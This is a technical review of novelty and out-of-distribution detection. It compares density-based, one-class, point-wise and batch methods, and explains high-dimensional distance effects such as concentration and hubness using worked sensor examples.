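# Novelty detection in high dimensions: density-based and point-wise out-of-distribution detection compared

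## Single odd inputs, thin regions and new groups

Novelty detection is the problem of recognising inputs to a working system that differ from the data its builders had. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and, without some check, labels it as one of its foods. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, trace the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century, and list current uses in detecting card fraud, network intrusion and machine faults, and in medical diagnosis. Neural-network researchers took up the problem much later. Yang and colleagues date the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" to 2017, and link the field's rise to the finding that networks often classify inputs of unknown kinds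 with high confidence.

The reference data are the sample that counts as normal, usually the training data or a trusted record of past inputs. A novelty is an input from a process that the reference data do not represent. This definition concerns where an input comes from, so a novelty may look perfectly ordinary. Many detectors do not work on the raw image or text at all. They work on its embedding, the vector by which a trained network represents it, and measure distances or densities among such vectors. (Distances between random points tend to even out as the number of dimensions grows, so the choice of space needs a check of its own.)

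### A sensor with one reading

A sensor's normal readings might, after rescaling, follow a standard Gaussian, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The density at a point is the probability per unit of length there, or per unit of volume when an input has many coordinates. The sensor's density is about 0.40 at a reading of 0, 0.24 at 1, 0.058 at 1.96 and 0.004 at 3. Any reading is possible, but about 95% of the probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. This interval is a level set, the region where the density exceeds a chosen value, here 0.058. Ruff and colleagues use the same curve to explain an assumption behind most detectors, that some bounded region holds most of the normal data.

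A detector assigns each input a score, with high values for unusual inputs. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the density, which for this sensor works out as

$$s(x) = -\log p(x) \approx 0.92 + x^2/2.$$

A reading of 0 scores 0.92, a reading of 1.96 scores 2.84 and a reading of 3 scores 5.42. The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds the threshold. With the threshold at 2.84, it flags 5% of normal readings, which is its false positive rate. Raising the threshold to 5.42 cuts that rate to about 0.3%, but the detector then misses every novelty between −3 and 3.

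The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random novelty scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a fault drives readings to 2.5, the AUROC is about 0.99. If the sensor instead sticks near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC falls to about 0.06, because nearly all normal readings lie further out than the faulty ones. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use this case, a narrow Gaussian inside a wide one, to show that density can be higher on novel data than on normal data even when the density model is exactly right.

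Density also depends on the coordinates. If we replace each reading with its percentile among normal readings, the normal readings spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a density of 1 throughout. The thin tails disappear, although the sensor has not changed.

### Three questions about the same data

One can ask whether a single input is unusual. A reading of 3 is, and its score records by how much.

We can find where the reference data are thin without any new input. For the sensor, the thin regions lie beyond 1.96 on either side. For a sensor with normal readings around both 0 and 10, they would also include the stretch in between. A region of low density between or beside dense ones is called a density gap. The reference data offer little guidance in a gap, but the gap is not evidence that any input will ever fall there.

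And one can ask whether the new inputs form a group that the reference data do not predict. Suppose 1,000 readings arrive, of which 940 are normal and 60 come from a worn part that always produces a value between 0.95 and 1.05. No reading in that interval scores above 1.47, far below the threshold of 2.84, so a detector that takes readings singly lets all 60 through. The reference data predict about 24 readings in the interval. About 83 turn up. Chance variation in such a count is around 5, so the surplus is unmistakable, even though nobody can tell which of the 83 came from the worn part. (A search over many intervals would need a stricter standard, but this surplus would survive it.)

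Ruff and colleagues call a set of related points like this a group or collective anomaly. They give a wave of similar network attacks as an example and note that each point may be normal on its own. Yang and colleagues leave collective anomalies out of their survey and concentrate on single points, which they consider the more popular target in practice. A reader who comes to the subject through the OOD literature will therefore mostly find work on single inputs.

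These questions are easily confused because one event can make the answer to all of them yes. If the worn part drives 40 of the 1,000 readings to about 6, each of the 40 is unusual, each lies where the reference data are thin, and together they form a new group. The detector flags all 40 and about 48 of the 960 normal readings, raising about 88 separate alarms. Somebody still has to notice that 40 of them belong together, and the scores are a poor guide because they measure distance from normal but not direction, so readings of 6 and −6 get the same score.

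### Most density detectors also work point by point

Density methods fit a region to normal data, and one-class detectors learn a boundary around it without examples of novelties, but both usually score new inputs one at a time. The common distinction between density methods, which find regions, and OOD methods, which judge points, is therefore only partly right. The detector that Ruff and colleagues define takes a single point and returns +1 if it is inside the level set and −1 if it is outside. The Python library scikit-learn works similarly. Its *Novelty and Outlier Detection* guide describes how a user fits a model to training data, obtains a raw score for each new observation, and applies a threshold to classify it. Each new observation's score does not depend on the others in the batch.

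According to the scikit-learn documentation, novelties can form a dense cluster as long as the cluster lies in a low-density region of the training data. This condition describes when the method still works, and the cluster's own density does not contribute to any score.

According to Ruff and colleagues, the standard assumption is that normal data concentrate and anomalies do not. Kernel density estimation, which builds a density by summing a small bump over each reference point, and the one-class support vector machine, a widely used boundary method, both implicitly treat anomalies as uniform over the whole space. This is a sensible default when nothing is known about the anomalies, but it fits badly with a search for groups of failures, which looks for places where new inputs concentrate. The assumption won't make either method miss a remote cluster, but neither method gives a cluster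 more weight than the same number of scattered anomalies.

Two differences separate the methods better than "regions against points", and the first is what they estimate. Density and one-class detectors estimate a region of normal data, while point-wise OOD detectors mostly estimate how a trained network reacts to an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the point-wise detectors into those that measure how far an input's embedding lies from the training embeddings, and those that use the logits, the network's raw class scores, to gauge how unsure it is about which known label to assign. Neither quantity directly measures whether the input comes from another distribution. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog a truck, because nothing in its training rewarded features that set dogs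 apart. Li and colleagues accept that such detectors can do reasonably well on benchmarks, but claim that some of their errors are irreducible. The two families also overlap, since a density fitted to a network's embeddings estimates a region of normal reactions.

A batch comparison also differs from the detectors described so far by using the rest of the new inputs in its decision. It compares the local density of a batch with that of the reference data.

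### Names for neighbouring tasks

Yang and colleagues sort the field's overlapping terms by what changes in the data and by what the system must produce. They distinguish semantic shift, in which inputs from new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but look different.

Outlier detection starts with all the observations and picks out the few that differ from the majority, such as a few other digits in a collection of sevens. People use it mostly in data mining, but also to clean data sets. Novelty detection has a training stage. For example, a detector learns from six of the ten digits and must then flag the other four, but it doesn't have to tell the six apart. In open-set recognition, the system must also classify the six known digits correctly. Mainstream OOD detection is the same problem as open-set recognition, but researchers test it differently. Open-set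 researchers split one data set by class, while OOD researchers use a second data set as the novelties, such as SVHN (photographed house numbers) against CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). OOD researchers also permit extra training data that open-set researchers discourage.

Anomaly detection is the broadest of the terms, covering any departure from a predefined normality, whether semantic or covariate. None of these tasks requires finding a group of inputs. The closest related topic that Yang and colleagues discuss is novelty discovery, where the goal is to find new classes in the unlabelled part of a complete but only partly labelled collection. Unknown classes may even dominate the unlabelled part.

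Writers use "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" differently enough to cause misreadings. Ruff and colleagues report that, when cats are the normal class, some writers call a dog an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm an outlier, and a newly arisen breed a novelty. Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction because the methods are essentially the same. Under the definition above, the dog and the new breed are novelties, while the LaPerm is a rare normal input. The meaning of "false positive rate" also varies. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positive class, the reverse of the convention used for the sensor, so their false positive rate is the share of novelties that pass as normal. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

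### A novelty need not be a failure

People who run a model usually care about its mistakes, and look for novel inputs because they expect mistakes there. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) separates novelty from error by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. Unlike the reference distribution, the scope depends on the particular model, and the two only partly overlap.

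Their brightened photographs show that an input can be novel without causing failure. Their image classifier was 93.7% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and still 80.4% accurate when they brightened the images by a factor of 2. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. The classifier also failed on familiar inputs, misclassifying 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

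Guérin and colleagues used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. On test sets made of new classes, the most favourable case, the median was below 93%. That figure overstates the detector's usefulness, because it depends on how common novelties are in the test. A classifier with 6.3% error makes 630 mistakes on 10,000 familiar images. If the test also includes 10,000 images of unknown classes, all of which the classifier must get wrong, perfect novelty detection catches 94% of the total errors. With only 100 such images, it catches 14%.

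Robots show the same mismatch. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, a 2024 study of runtime monitoring, a pair of mobile robot arms closed boxes in 91% of familiar trials but in 41% of trials with boxes scaled beyond the training examples. Embedding-based detectors treated atypical states as failures and raised alarms on many successful runs. Some safety engineers now plan for separate monitors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), working on runway detection for landing aircraft, distinguish checks for operating conditions, distance from the training data, and inputs outside the model's scope.

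A failure cluster is a set of inputs that lie close together and on which a model fails for a shared reason. Some evidence suggests that failures have this structure. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) compares the distributions of eight hardware measurements that feed a runtime-prediction model. On all eight, the out-of-distribution inputs, where the model fails badly, follow a different pattern from the training data, though no single measurement was enough to detect failure. The differences rule out pure noise as the explanation, but eight separate distributions cannot show that the failing inputs lie close together. A failure cluster can also consist of familiar inputs in their usual numbers. Comparing densities will never reveal such a cluster, so somebody has to check the model's answers.

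| Kind of method | What it needs | What it outputs | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and one-class detectors | Reference data, in a space where distances are informative | A region of normal data, and a score for each new input | Novelties inside dense normal regions; whether flagged inputs belong together |
| Point-wise OOD detectors | A trained network, often with its training data | A score for each new input, from its embedding or logits | Novelties that draw an ordinary reaction from the network; whether flagged inputs belong together |
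| Batch comparisons | Reference data and a batch of new inputs, in the same space | Regions that hold more new inputs than the reference data predict | A lone novelty; groups too small to stand out from chance; failures on familiar inputs in their usual numbers |

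## Checking whether distances are informative in the chosen space

Density estimates, nearest-neighbour scores and batch comparisons all rely on distances between vectors. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and distances behave differently in that many dimensions than in two. This can make a detector useless, but it can also make some novelties easier to find, depending on how the coordinates vary together and how many of them the novelty affects.

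### A panel of a thousand sensors

Suppose a machine carries 1,000 sensors like the one described earlier, each with independent standard Gaussian readings, so that one input is a point in d = 1,000 dimensions. Take two normal inputs, x and y. Their difference has a variance of 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them averages 2d. Its standard deviation is only √(8d), because independent fluctuations largely cancel. The distance itself therefore comes out close to

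$$\|x-y\| \approx \sqrt{2d} \pm 1.$$

At d = 1,000 this distance is 44.7, give or take 1, a relative spread of about 2%, compared with about 52% in two dimensions. Distances between random points tend to become nearly equal as the dimension grows, which is called distance concentration. Among 10,000 normal inputs to the panel, the farthest from a given input is only about 16% farther away than the nearest.

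The same cancellation keeps an input's distance from the centre close to √d, here 31.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly all normal inputs sit in a thin shell at that radius, and none come near the centre, although the density is highest there. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times that on the shell, but the shell has so much more volume that it holds nearly all the probability. Such a region is called the typical set, and in high dimensions it need not contain the point of highest density.

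This matters for the score from the one-sensor example. For the panel, the negative log density is 919 + r²/2, where r is the input's length. Normal inputs score about 1,419, with a standard deviation of 22. A dead panel that reads zero everywhere scores 919, the lowest value possible, so a detector that flags high scores never catches it. A panel whose sensors all stick near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a length of about 3.2 and escapes in the same way. Yet a rule that flags unusual lengths in either direction would catch every such panel. The extra dimensions have made this fault obvious, and only the density score misses it. (Learned likelihoods can fail similarly, partly for other reasons.)

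### The conditions for concentration

Independent coordinates make the calculation easy, but concentration does not require them. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved a more general result. They fix the number of reference points and let the dimension m grow. Let D be the distance between a random query and a random reference point. If, for some p > 0,

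$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{\left(E[D^p]\right)^2} \to 0,$$

then for every ε > 0 the probability that the farthest point lies within a factor 1 + ε of the nearest tends to 1. The proof divides each D^p by its average. A vanishing variance forces every one of these ratios towards 1, so the largest and smallest also tend to 1, and so does their quotient. The quantity in the condition is the relative variance. For the sensor panel, with p = 2, it equals 2/d.

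In one of their examples, each coordinate adds half of the previous one to fresh noise, so every pair of coordinates is correlated, yet the data still meet the condition. The theorem therefore doesn't assume independent coordinates, contrary to the usual objection, though some other concentration theorems do. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance was about 10⁷ in one dimension and about 4 in twenty dimensions. The correlated data behaved almost identically. But points on a flat two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions kept roughly the same contrast between distances as ordinary one- or two-dimensional data.

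*On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) shows that when every coordinate is drawn independently from one distribution, relative contrast shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Relative contrast is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest. The Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences, gave higher contrast than the Euclidean distance in 97.1% of trials with ten uniform points in twenty dimensions. By the paper's limit formula for two points, the advantage is a factor of √(5/3), or 1.29, about the same gain as deleting 40% of the coordinates. The gain is modest because contrast still falls at the same rate, and higher contrast doesn't establish that the nearest points are the relevant ones.

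*When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful* (Durrant and Kabán, 2009) proves the converse, that given enough reference points, near and far points remain separated if the relative variance does not vanish. The paper applies this to models in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus independent noise. As coordinates are added, Euclidean distances keep their contrast if the factors' total contribution grows as fast as the noise, but lose it if only a fixed handful of coordinates carries the factors, because the noise eventually outweighs them.

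They also dispute the idea that data with many hidden factors must concentrate. In one simulation, the number of factors grew along with the number of coordinates, and contrast held up. The Gaussian case helps to explain this. If the data have variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their principal axes, the relative variance of the squared distance is

$$\frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

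Durrant and Kabán drew their weights at random between 0 and 3. Because every weight is positive, all the coordinates tend to rise and fall together along one dominant direction, and d_eff settles at about 1.8 however many factors there are. The simulation refutes a rule based on the number of factors, but it is consistent with one based on the number of directions that carry most of the variance. More generally, von Brünken and Zimek consider intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary locally, a better explanation of concentration than the number of coordinates.

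### Hubs

High dimension also skews how often each reference point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average is k by construction, and in low dimensions most points stay fairly near it. As the dimension grows, a few points, called hubs, appear in very many neighbour lists, while most appear in few or none. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) treat this hubness as an aspect of the curse of dimensionality, alongside distance concentration.

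In the sensor panel, some points appear in many neighbour lists partly because their vectors are slightly shorter. The expected squared distance from x to another normal input is d plus the squared length of x, so shorter vectors are closer on average to other normal inputs. By a rough calculation with 10,000 reference points and k = 10, a point of average length appears in about one neighbour list, while a point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average (911 instead of 1,000) appears in about 65.

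A nearest-neighbour detector then depends heavily on a small part of its reference data. If a hub is a corrupt file, it lowers the scores of many inputs, and a method that groups inputs by shared neighbours may join unrelated ones through it. Centring the vectors and scaling each to length one removes this cause of hubs, but it also discards the original lengths, which were the only sign of the fault in the panel stuck near zero.

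### How much data a density estimate needs

Kernel density estimation has to choose a width h for the bump at each reference point. Wide bumps blur the density, which contributes a squared bias proportional to h⁴ when the density is smooth. Narrow bumps leave few points under each one, which contributes a variance proportional to 1/(nhᵈ) for n reference points. The best compromise gives a mean squared error that falls as

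$$n^{-4/(4+d)}.$$

Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension, 11 times as much in ten, and 67 million times as much in a hundred.

The standard Gaussian allows an exact calculation. With Gaussian bumps, the mean squared error at the centre, relative to the squared true density, is

$$\left[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right]^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(h^2(h^2+2)\right)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right].$$

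Choosing the best h and asking for a relative error below 0.1 gives these sample sizes:

| Dimensions | Reference points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 20 | about 19 trillion |

The first four figures agree with the well-known table in Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook on density estimation, which stops at ten dimensions.

These numbers rule out an accurate general-purpose density estimate in a raw embedding of 1,000 independent directions, but not detection. A detector only has to rank novelties above normal inputs, which it can do even if its density values are badly wrong in scale. If the data lie close to a surface of low intrinsic dimension, an estimator that adapts to the surface also needs far fewer points than the number of coordinates suggests. A stronger assumption, such as a single Gaussian per class, reduces the data needed too, but the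 assumed shape may be wrong.

### Informative coordinates and irrelevant ones

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, complain that writers lump several problems together as the "curse of dimensionality", including distance concentration and irrelevant coordinates that hide relevant ones. Concentration also makes scores derived from distances numerically similar, though the scores can still be in the right order. *CFOF* (2019), which proposes an outlier score designed to resist concentration, credits the survey with observing this similarity.

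In their 2012 conference tutorial, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, the same researchers drew 100,000 points from a standard Gaussian and placed one outlier two standard deviations out in every coordinate. In one dimension, such a point is barely unusual. In 100 dimensions, its typical distance from a normal point is √500, or 22.4, against 14.1 between normal points, and both distances vary by only about 1. They concluded that concentration "per se is not the main problem". They then kept the dimension at 100 and varied how many of the outlier's coordinates were unusual, drawing the rest from the same Gaussian. They concluded that these irrelevant coordinates can mask an outlier.

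The sensor panel illustrates both effects. Suppose a fault shifts all 1,000 readings by 0.3. A detector that uses the size of a single reading achieves an AUROC of 0.51, hardly better than chance, while one that uses the squared length of the whole panel achieves 0.91. Now suppose the fault shifts only ten readings, by 2 each. A detector that used only those ten would achieve an AUROC above 0.99, but the squared length of the whole panel achieves about 0.73, compared with 0.91 for the first fault, even though the number of coordinates is the same.

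Real collections usually contain groups. In *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) found the same division for grouped data, using artificial data sets of 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with up to 640 coordinates. Relative contrast fell with dimension whether or not the coordinates were informative. The clusters still became easy to separate when every coordinate helped to distinguish them. But when only the first ten coordinates did and the rest were noise, the clusters were barely separable at 640 dimensions, where the probability that a member of a point's own cluster ranked nearer than an outsider (the AUROC) stayed below 0.6.

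Because distance rankings remain useful in higher dimensions than absolute distances do, Houle and colleagues recommend deriving a second distance from the first. They list each point's s nearest neighbours and count how many each pair of points shares, with s roughly equal to the size of a cluster. This improved the ranking substantially where the original distance already separated the clusters to some degree, but it cannot recover a distinction that the original ranking lacks.

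Clusters make distances more informative for normal inputs than for novelties. Beyer and colleagues point out that nearest neighbours are meaningful in clustered data when the query falls inside a cluster. When the query falls outside all the clusters, as a novelty often does, its distances to them become similar, and choosing the nearest cluster is as arbitrary as choosing the nearest point in high-dimensional data without clusters. The novelty's large distance from all the known data may still be enough to detect it, but its nearest known group is weak evidence of what it is.

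Distance concentration can also serve as the basis of a detector. *DOD* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) treats each observation's list of distances to the others as a profile. It measures how much every two profiles differ, then scores each observation by how far its row of differences departs from the median row. As the dimension grows with the sample size fixed, the probability that every outlier scores higher than every normal observation approaches 1.

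That result requires coordinates that have bounded fourth moments and, after some reordering, depend only weakly on one another. It also requires that the average difference per coordinate between outliers and normal data, in mean or in variance, not approach zero as coordinates are added. A shift of 0.3 in every sensor meets this last condition. With 1,000 sensors, the shift adds about 1.0 to the distance between a faulty panel and a normal one, which is no more than the natural spread of a single distance. With 10,000 sensors, it adds about 3.1. A fault confined to ten sensors fails the condition because its average over all coordinates goes to zero. Lee and Jeon's limit formula also implies that the distance version of the method can miss a lone outlier. If the outlier's lower variance exactly offsets its shift in mean, it lies at the usual distance from every normal point and gets no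 score. Because a deployed embedding has a fixed number of coordinates, a guarantee about growing dimension describes a tendency and gives no error rate for a particular model.

### What a reduction can discard

Removing coordinates that seem irrelevant can also remove novelties, because nobody knows in advance which coordinates an unforeseen failure will affect. Principal component analysis, the most common reduction method, keeps the directions with the largest variance in the reference data. Suppose normal data have a standard deviation of 1 in each of ten directions and 0.01 in each of another 990, and a novelty lies 0.5, or 50 standard deviations, from the mean along one of the low-variance directions. Reducing the data to ten dimensions preserves 99% of the variance but removes that deviation completely.

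The unreduced space has excellent contrast, with d_eff close to 10, but the novelty adds so little to Euclidean length that the AUROC is only about 0.52. Rescaling every direction to unit variance makes the novelty unmistakable, because its squared length rises by 2,500 against a standard deviation of 45. But rescaling also raises d_eff to 1,000, so the rescaled space would do very badly on a test of relative contrast. Good contrast is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a particular novelty. A practical compromise is to search for neighbours in the reduced coordinates and separately score the size of the part that the reduction removed, measured in standard deviations of the normal data.

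*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) made an influential case for learning the subspace during training. Its motivating example is a 2,048-dimensional cube filled evenly with 50,000 points, in which a smaller cube holding ten of them needs sides 0.9958 times as long. The paper also bounds the error of density estimates based on k-nearest-neighbour distances. Part of that bound depends on a similar quantity, (k/N)^(1/m), for N training points and m dimensions. With k = 10 and N = 50,000, it is 0.014 at two dimensions and 0.43 at ten. These figures describe a worst case, because trained embeddings don't fill a cube evenly and the bound leaves its constants unspecified.

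Their method computes each class score from only the s coordinates that contribute most to it. For example, a coordinate that responds to tails may be used for the dog class but not for the laptop class. At test time, the detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training embedding. The method was tested with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) as the normal data and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The share of novel images wrongly accepted fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, averaged over the test sets, while classification accuracy hardly changed (75.59% against 75.14%). An intermediate subspace size worked best, and subspaces that were too small lost information needed to separate novel images from normal ones.

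The experiment supports the training method more directly than it does the geometric explanation. The masks act on the class scores, while the test-time distance uses the full embedding scaled to unit length. The new training may have improved the features for reasons largely unrelated to the number of dimensions. The method also cannot help someone who receives a finished embedding and cannot retrain the network. A network discards information long before anyone reduces the dimension of its output. For example, training the truck-and-car classifier did not require it to learn features of dogs. Classifiers can also retain feature directions that are irrelevant to novelty.

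Averaging is also a reduction, though people often don't think of it as one. Some retrieval systems represent a text or image by a set of vectors, one for each word or patch. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2026) uses the relative-variance criterion to study when searches over such sets keep the contrast between near and far. Averaging all the distances between two sets can destroy contrast that the individual vectors had. Summing the distances from each query vector to its nearest counterpart preserves it, under conditions that include a sufficiently strong gap between near and far in the original vectors. Similarly, averaging over hundreds of image patches can dilute a failure visible in only one. The paper's new theorems cover sets of vectors, searches with metadata filters, and sparse vectors, so they do not establish that distances in an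 ordinary single-vector embedding are informative.

### Checks to run before fitting a detector

Beyer and colleagues recommend looking at the distribution of distances before relying on nearest neighbours. One way to do this is to divide each held-out normal input's median distance to the reference data by its distance to the k-th nearest reference point. On about 13,500 images described by 64 colour features, they found that for 15% of queries, at least half the data lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. The share of queries rose to 50% when they used the distance to the tenth neighbour instead. The ratio has no universal cut-off, but shuffling each coordinate independently among the reference points provides a baseline, because it preserves each coordinate's distribution while removing the dependence between coordinates. If the real ratio barely exceeds the shuffled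 one, the joint structure adds little contrast, and another layer or embedding is more likely to help than principal components of the current one.

A high ratio also needs checking, because duplicate inputs produce very small nearest distances without making the space informative. Lakshman and colleagues prove that a large enough distance penalty for mismatched metadata can stabilise an otherwise unstable search, but the resulting contrast comes from the metadata.

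Local intrinsic dimension can be estimated from how quickly neighbours accumulate. Near a point in an m-dimensional region, the number of neighbours within radius r grows roughly as rᵐ. If the twentieth neighbour is 1.07 times as far away as the tenth, m is about log 2 / log 1.07, or 10. If it is 1.41 times as far away, m is about 2. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate uses all k distances r₁ to r_k:

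$$\hat m(x) = -\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

Dimensionality reduction and local density estimation are more promising when the estimated intrinsic dimension is low across the data. An estimate in the tens is a reason to use neighbour rankings or a simple parametric model instead. If estimates differ widely between regions, a single radius will not suit all of them.

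The estimates may be unreliable, because in high dimensions even the nearest neighbours may be too distant to reveal local structure. Beyer and colleagues tried an older method that counts the boxes the data occupy. It gave a reasonable estimate of 1.6 for an artificial data set of known dimension 2, but failed on two real data sets because most points fell in boxes of their own. They also warn that points drawn from the corners of a high-dimensional cube are among the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search, even though the set of corners has a fractal dimension of zero.

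Hubness can be measured by counting how often each reference point appears in the others' neighbour lists, then calculating the skewness of those counts and the share that belongs to the top 1% of points. If the counts are heavily concentrated, the first step is to inspect the hubs, which may be blank images or boilerplate text. If they are legitimate inputs, centring and scaling the vectors or switching to shared-neighbour distances may help. It makes sense to keep the original vector lengths as a separate score, given what scaling did to the stuck panel.

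Subsampling tests whether a score depends on which reference points were collected. The test splits the reference data into two random halves, scores the same held-out inputs against each, and compares the two rankings. Raw distances from a half are not directly comparable with those from the full sample, because halving the data at fixed k increases them by a factor of about 2^(1/m), where m is the intrinsic dimension. At m = 10, the increase is about 7%. If the rankings agree poorly, a larger k, more data or fewer dimensions may help. Good agreement does not guarantee that the neighbours are meaningful. On the sensor panel, the scores from the two halves would correlate at about 0.97 even though the neighbours are nearly arbitrary, because the distance to the tenth neighbour mostly reflects an input's length.

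If some inputs have group labels, the ranking test of Houle and colleagues can partly check whether distances are informative. For each labelled input, it gives the probability that a member of the same group is closer than a non-member. An embedding that scores near 0.5 (chance level) on known distinctions of the relevant kind, such as camera faults or document types, is a poor choice for detecting new ones. A high score applies only to the labelled distinctions, so a second embedding from a differently trained network is worth checking even when the first scores well.

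## Drawing a boundary around normal data

Once distances in a space look informative, the next step is to fit a region to the reference data, either by estimating the density everywhere and thresholding it or by estimating the boundary directly.

### The smallest region that holds most of the data

Kernel density estimation places a bump K of width h on each of the n reference points and averages them:

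$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

To turn the density estimate into a detector, one chooses the share α of normal inputs that may raise false alarms, then sets the threshold τ so that a share α of the reference points have an estimated density below τ. Ruff and colleagues call the result a plug-in detector.

In more than a few dimensions, this recipe sets the threshold too high if it uses the reference points' own densities, because each of those densities includes the peak of the point's own bump. With 1,000 reference points from a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions and h = 0.5, a typical point's own bump contributes about 170 times the density expected from all the others together. A threshold based on those densities would flag nearly every new normal input. Leaving out each point's own bump when computing its density fixes this, as does setting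 the threshold on held-out normal inputs.

The region the detector aims for is the minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of normal data:

$$C_\alpha = \arg\min_C \{\operatorname{vol}(C) : P(C) \ge 1-\alpha\} = \{x : p(x) > \tau_\alpha\}.$$

To see why this is also a level set, compare a level set with any other region of the same probability. The other region must leave out some part A of the level set and include an equally probable part B from outside it. The density is above τ throughout A and at most τ throughout B, so B has at least as much volume as A.

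A sensor might have normal readings in two equally large groups, centered on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% minimum-volume set then consists of two intervals, from −1.96 to 1.96 and from 8.04 to 11.96, with a total length of 7.8. A single central interval with the same probability would be 13.3 long because it would include the gap between the groups. A single Gaussian, the simplest density model, is even worse because its density peaks at 5, in the middle of the gap, so a reading of 5 would count as the most normal. A Gaussian mixture, which combines several Gaussians, can represent both groups.

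Ruff and colleagues also point out that density estimation amounts to estimating the level sets for every α at once, although a detector uses only one. Besides the steep growth in data requirements with dimension, this extra estimation is the main argument for one-class methods.

### What a density threshold assumes about novelties

If the density p of normal inputs and the density q of novelties were both known, the best detector at any given false positive rate would flag an input x when the ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (Kliger and Fleishman, 2018) starts from this result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If q is constant over the space, the ratio is large exactly where p is small, so thresholding p alone is optimal, but for other novelty distributions it generally is not.

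Suppose the single sensor described earlier can only return readings between −5 and 5, and a fault makes every reading in that range equally likely. Flagging readings beyond ±1.96 catches 61% of the faulty readings, with a 5% false positive rate. Flagging only readings above 1.645 has the same false positive rate but catches 34%.

If the fault instead adds 2 to every reading, the one-sided rule catches 64% of the faulty readings and the density rule catches 52%. The gap is larger for the worn part that always returns a value between 0.95 and 1.05. The density rule catches none of its readings, while a rule that flagged only that interval would catch all of them at a false positive rate of 2.4%, though nobody could write that rule without knowing the fault.

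Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make the assumption adjustable. They replace the uniform distribution with any reference distribution μ, here a guess about where novelties fall, and measure the density h of normal data relative to μ. They then prove that finding the set where h exceeds a level ρ is equivalent to an ordinary classification problem, with normal data in one class and draws from μ in the other. The level set minimises the error

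$$R = \frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{normal}) + \rho\,P(\text{accept}\mid\mu)}{1+\rho}.$$

For the sensor with a uniform μ, the density threshold of 0.058 corresponds to ρ = 0.58. The two-sided rule then has an error of 0.18 and the one-sided rule 0.28. Held-out normal data and artificial draws from μ are enough to estimate this error, so detectors can be compared without any real novelties. But the comparison is only as good as the choice of μ. According to Steinwart and colleagues, methods such as Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour estimates implicitly assume that μ is uniform.

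Whether μ is uniform also depends on the coordinates. If μ is uniform over the percentiles of the sensor's normal readings, h equals 1 everywhere, and no detector can do better than chance at separating normal readings from draws from μ. The choice of embedding therefore also determines which distribution of novelties counts as uniform.

The equivalence justifies the common practice of generating artificial novelties and training an ordinary classifier to separate them from normal data. Kliger and Fleishman note that drawing these novelties uniformly works poorly in high dimensions. If ten independent sensors each return readings between −5 and 5, about one uniform draw in 1,900 lands inside the region that holds 95% of normal data. With 100 sensors, the figure is about one in 10³⁵. Nearly all the draws lie so far from the normal data that they do little to help the classifier place the boundary.

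Their alternative uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They train the generator so that some of its output resembles normal data and some falls in nearby regions where normal data is sparse, then use the discriminator as the novelty detector. They report better results than conventional methods on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They concede that no generator can be designed to reproduce real novelties without examples of them.

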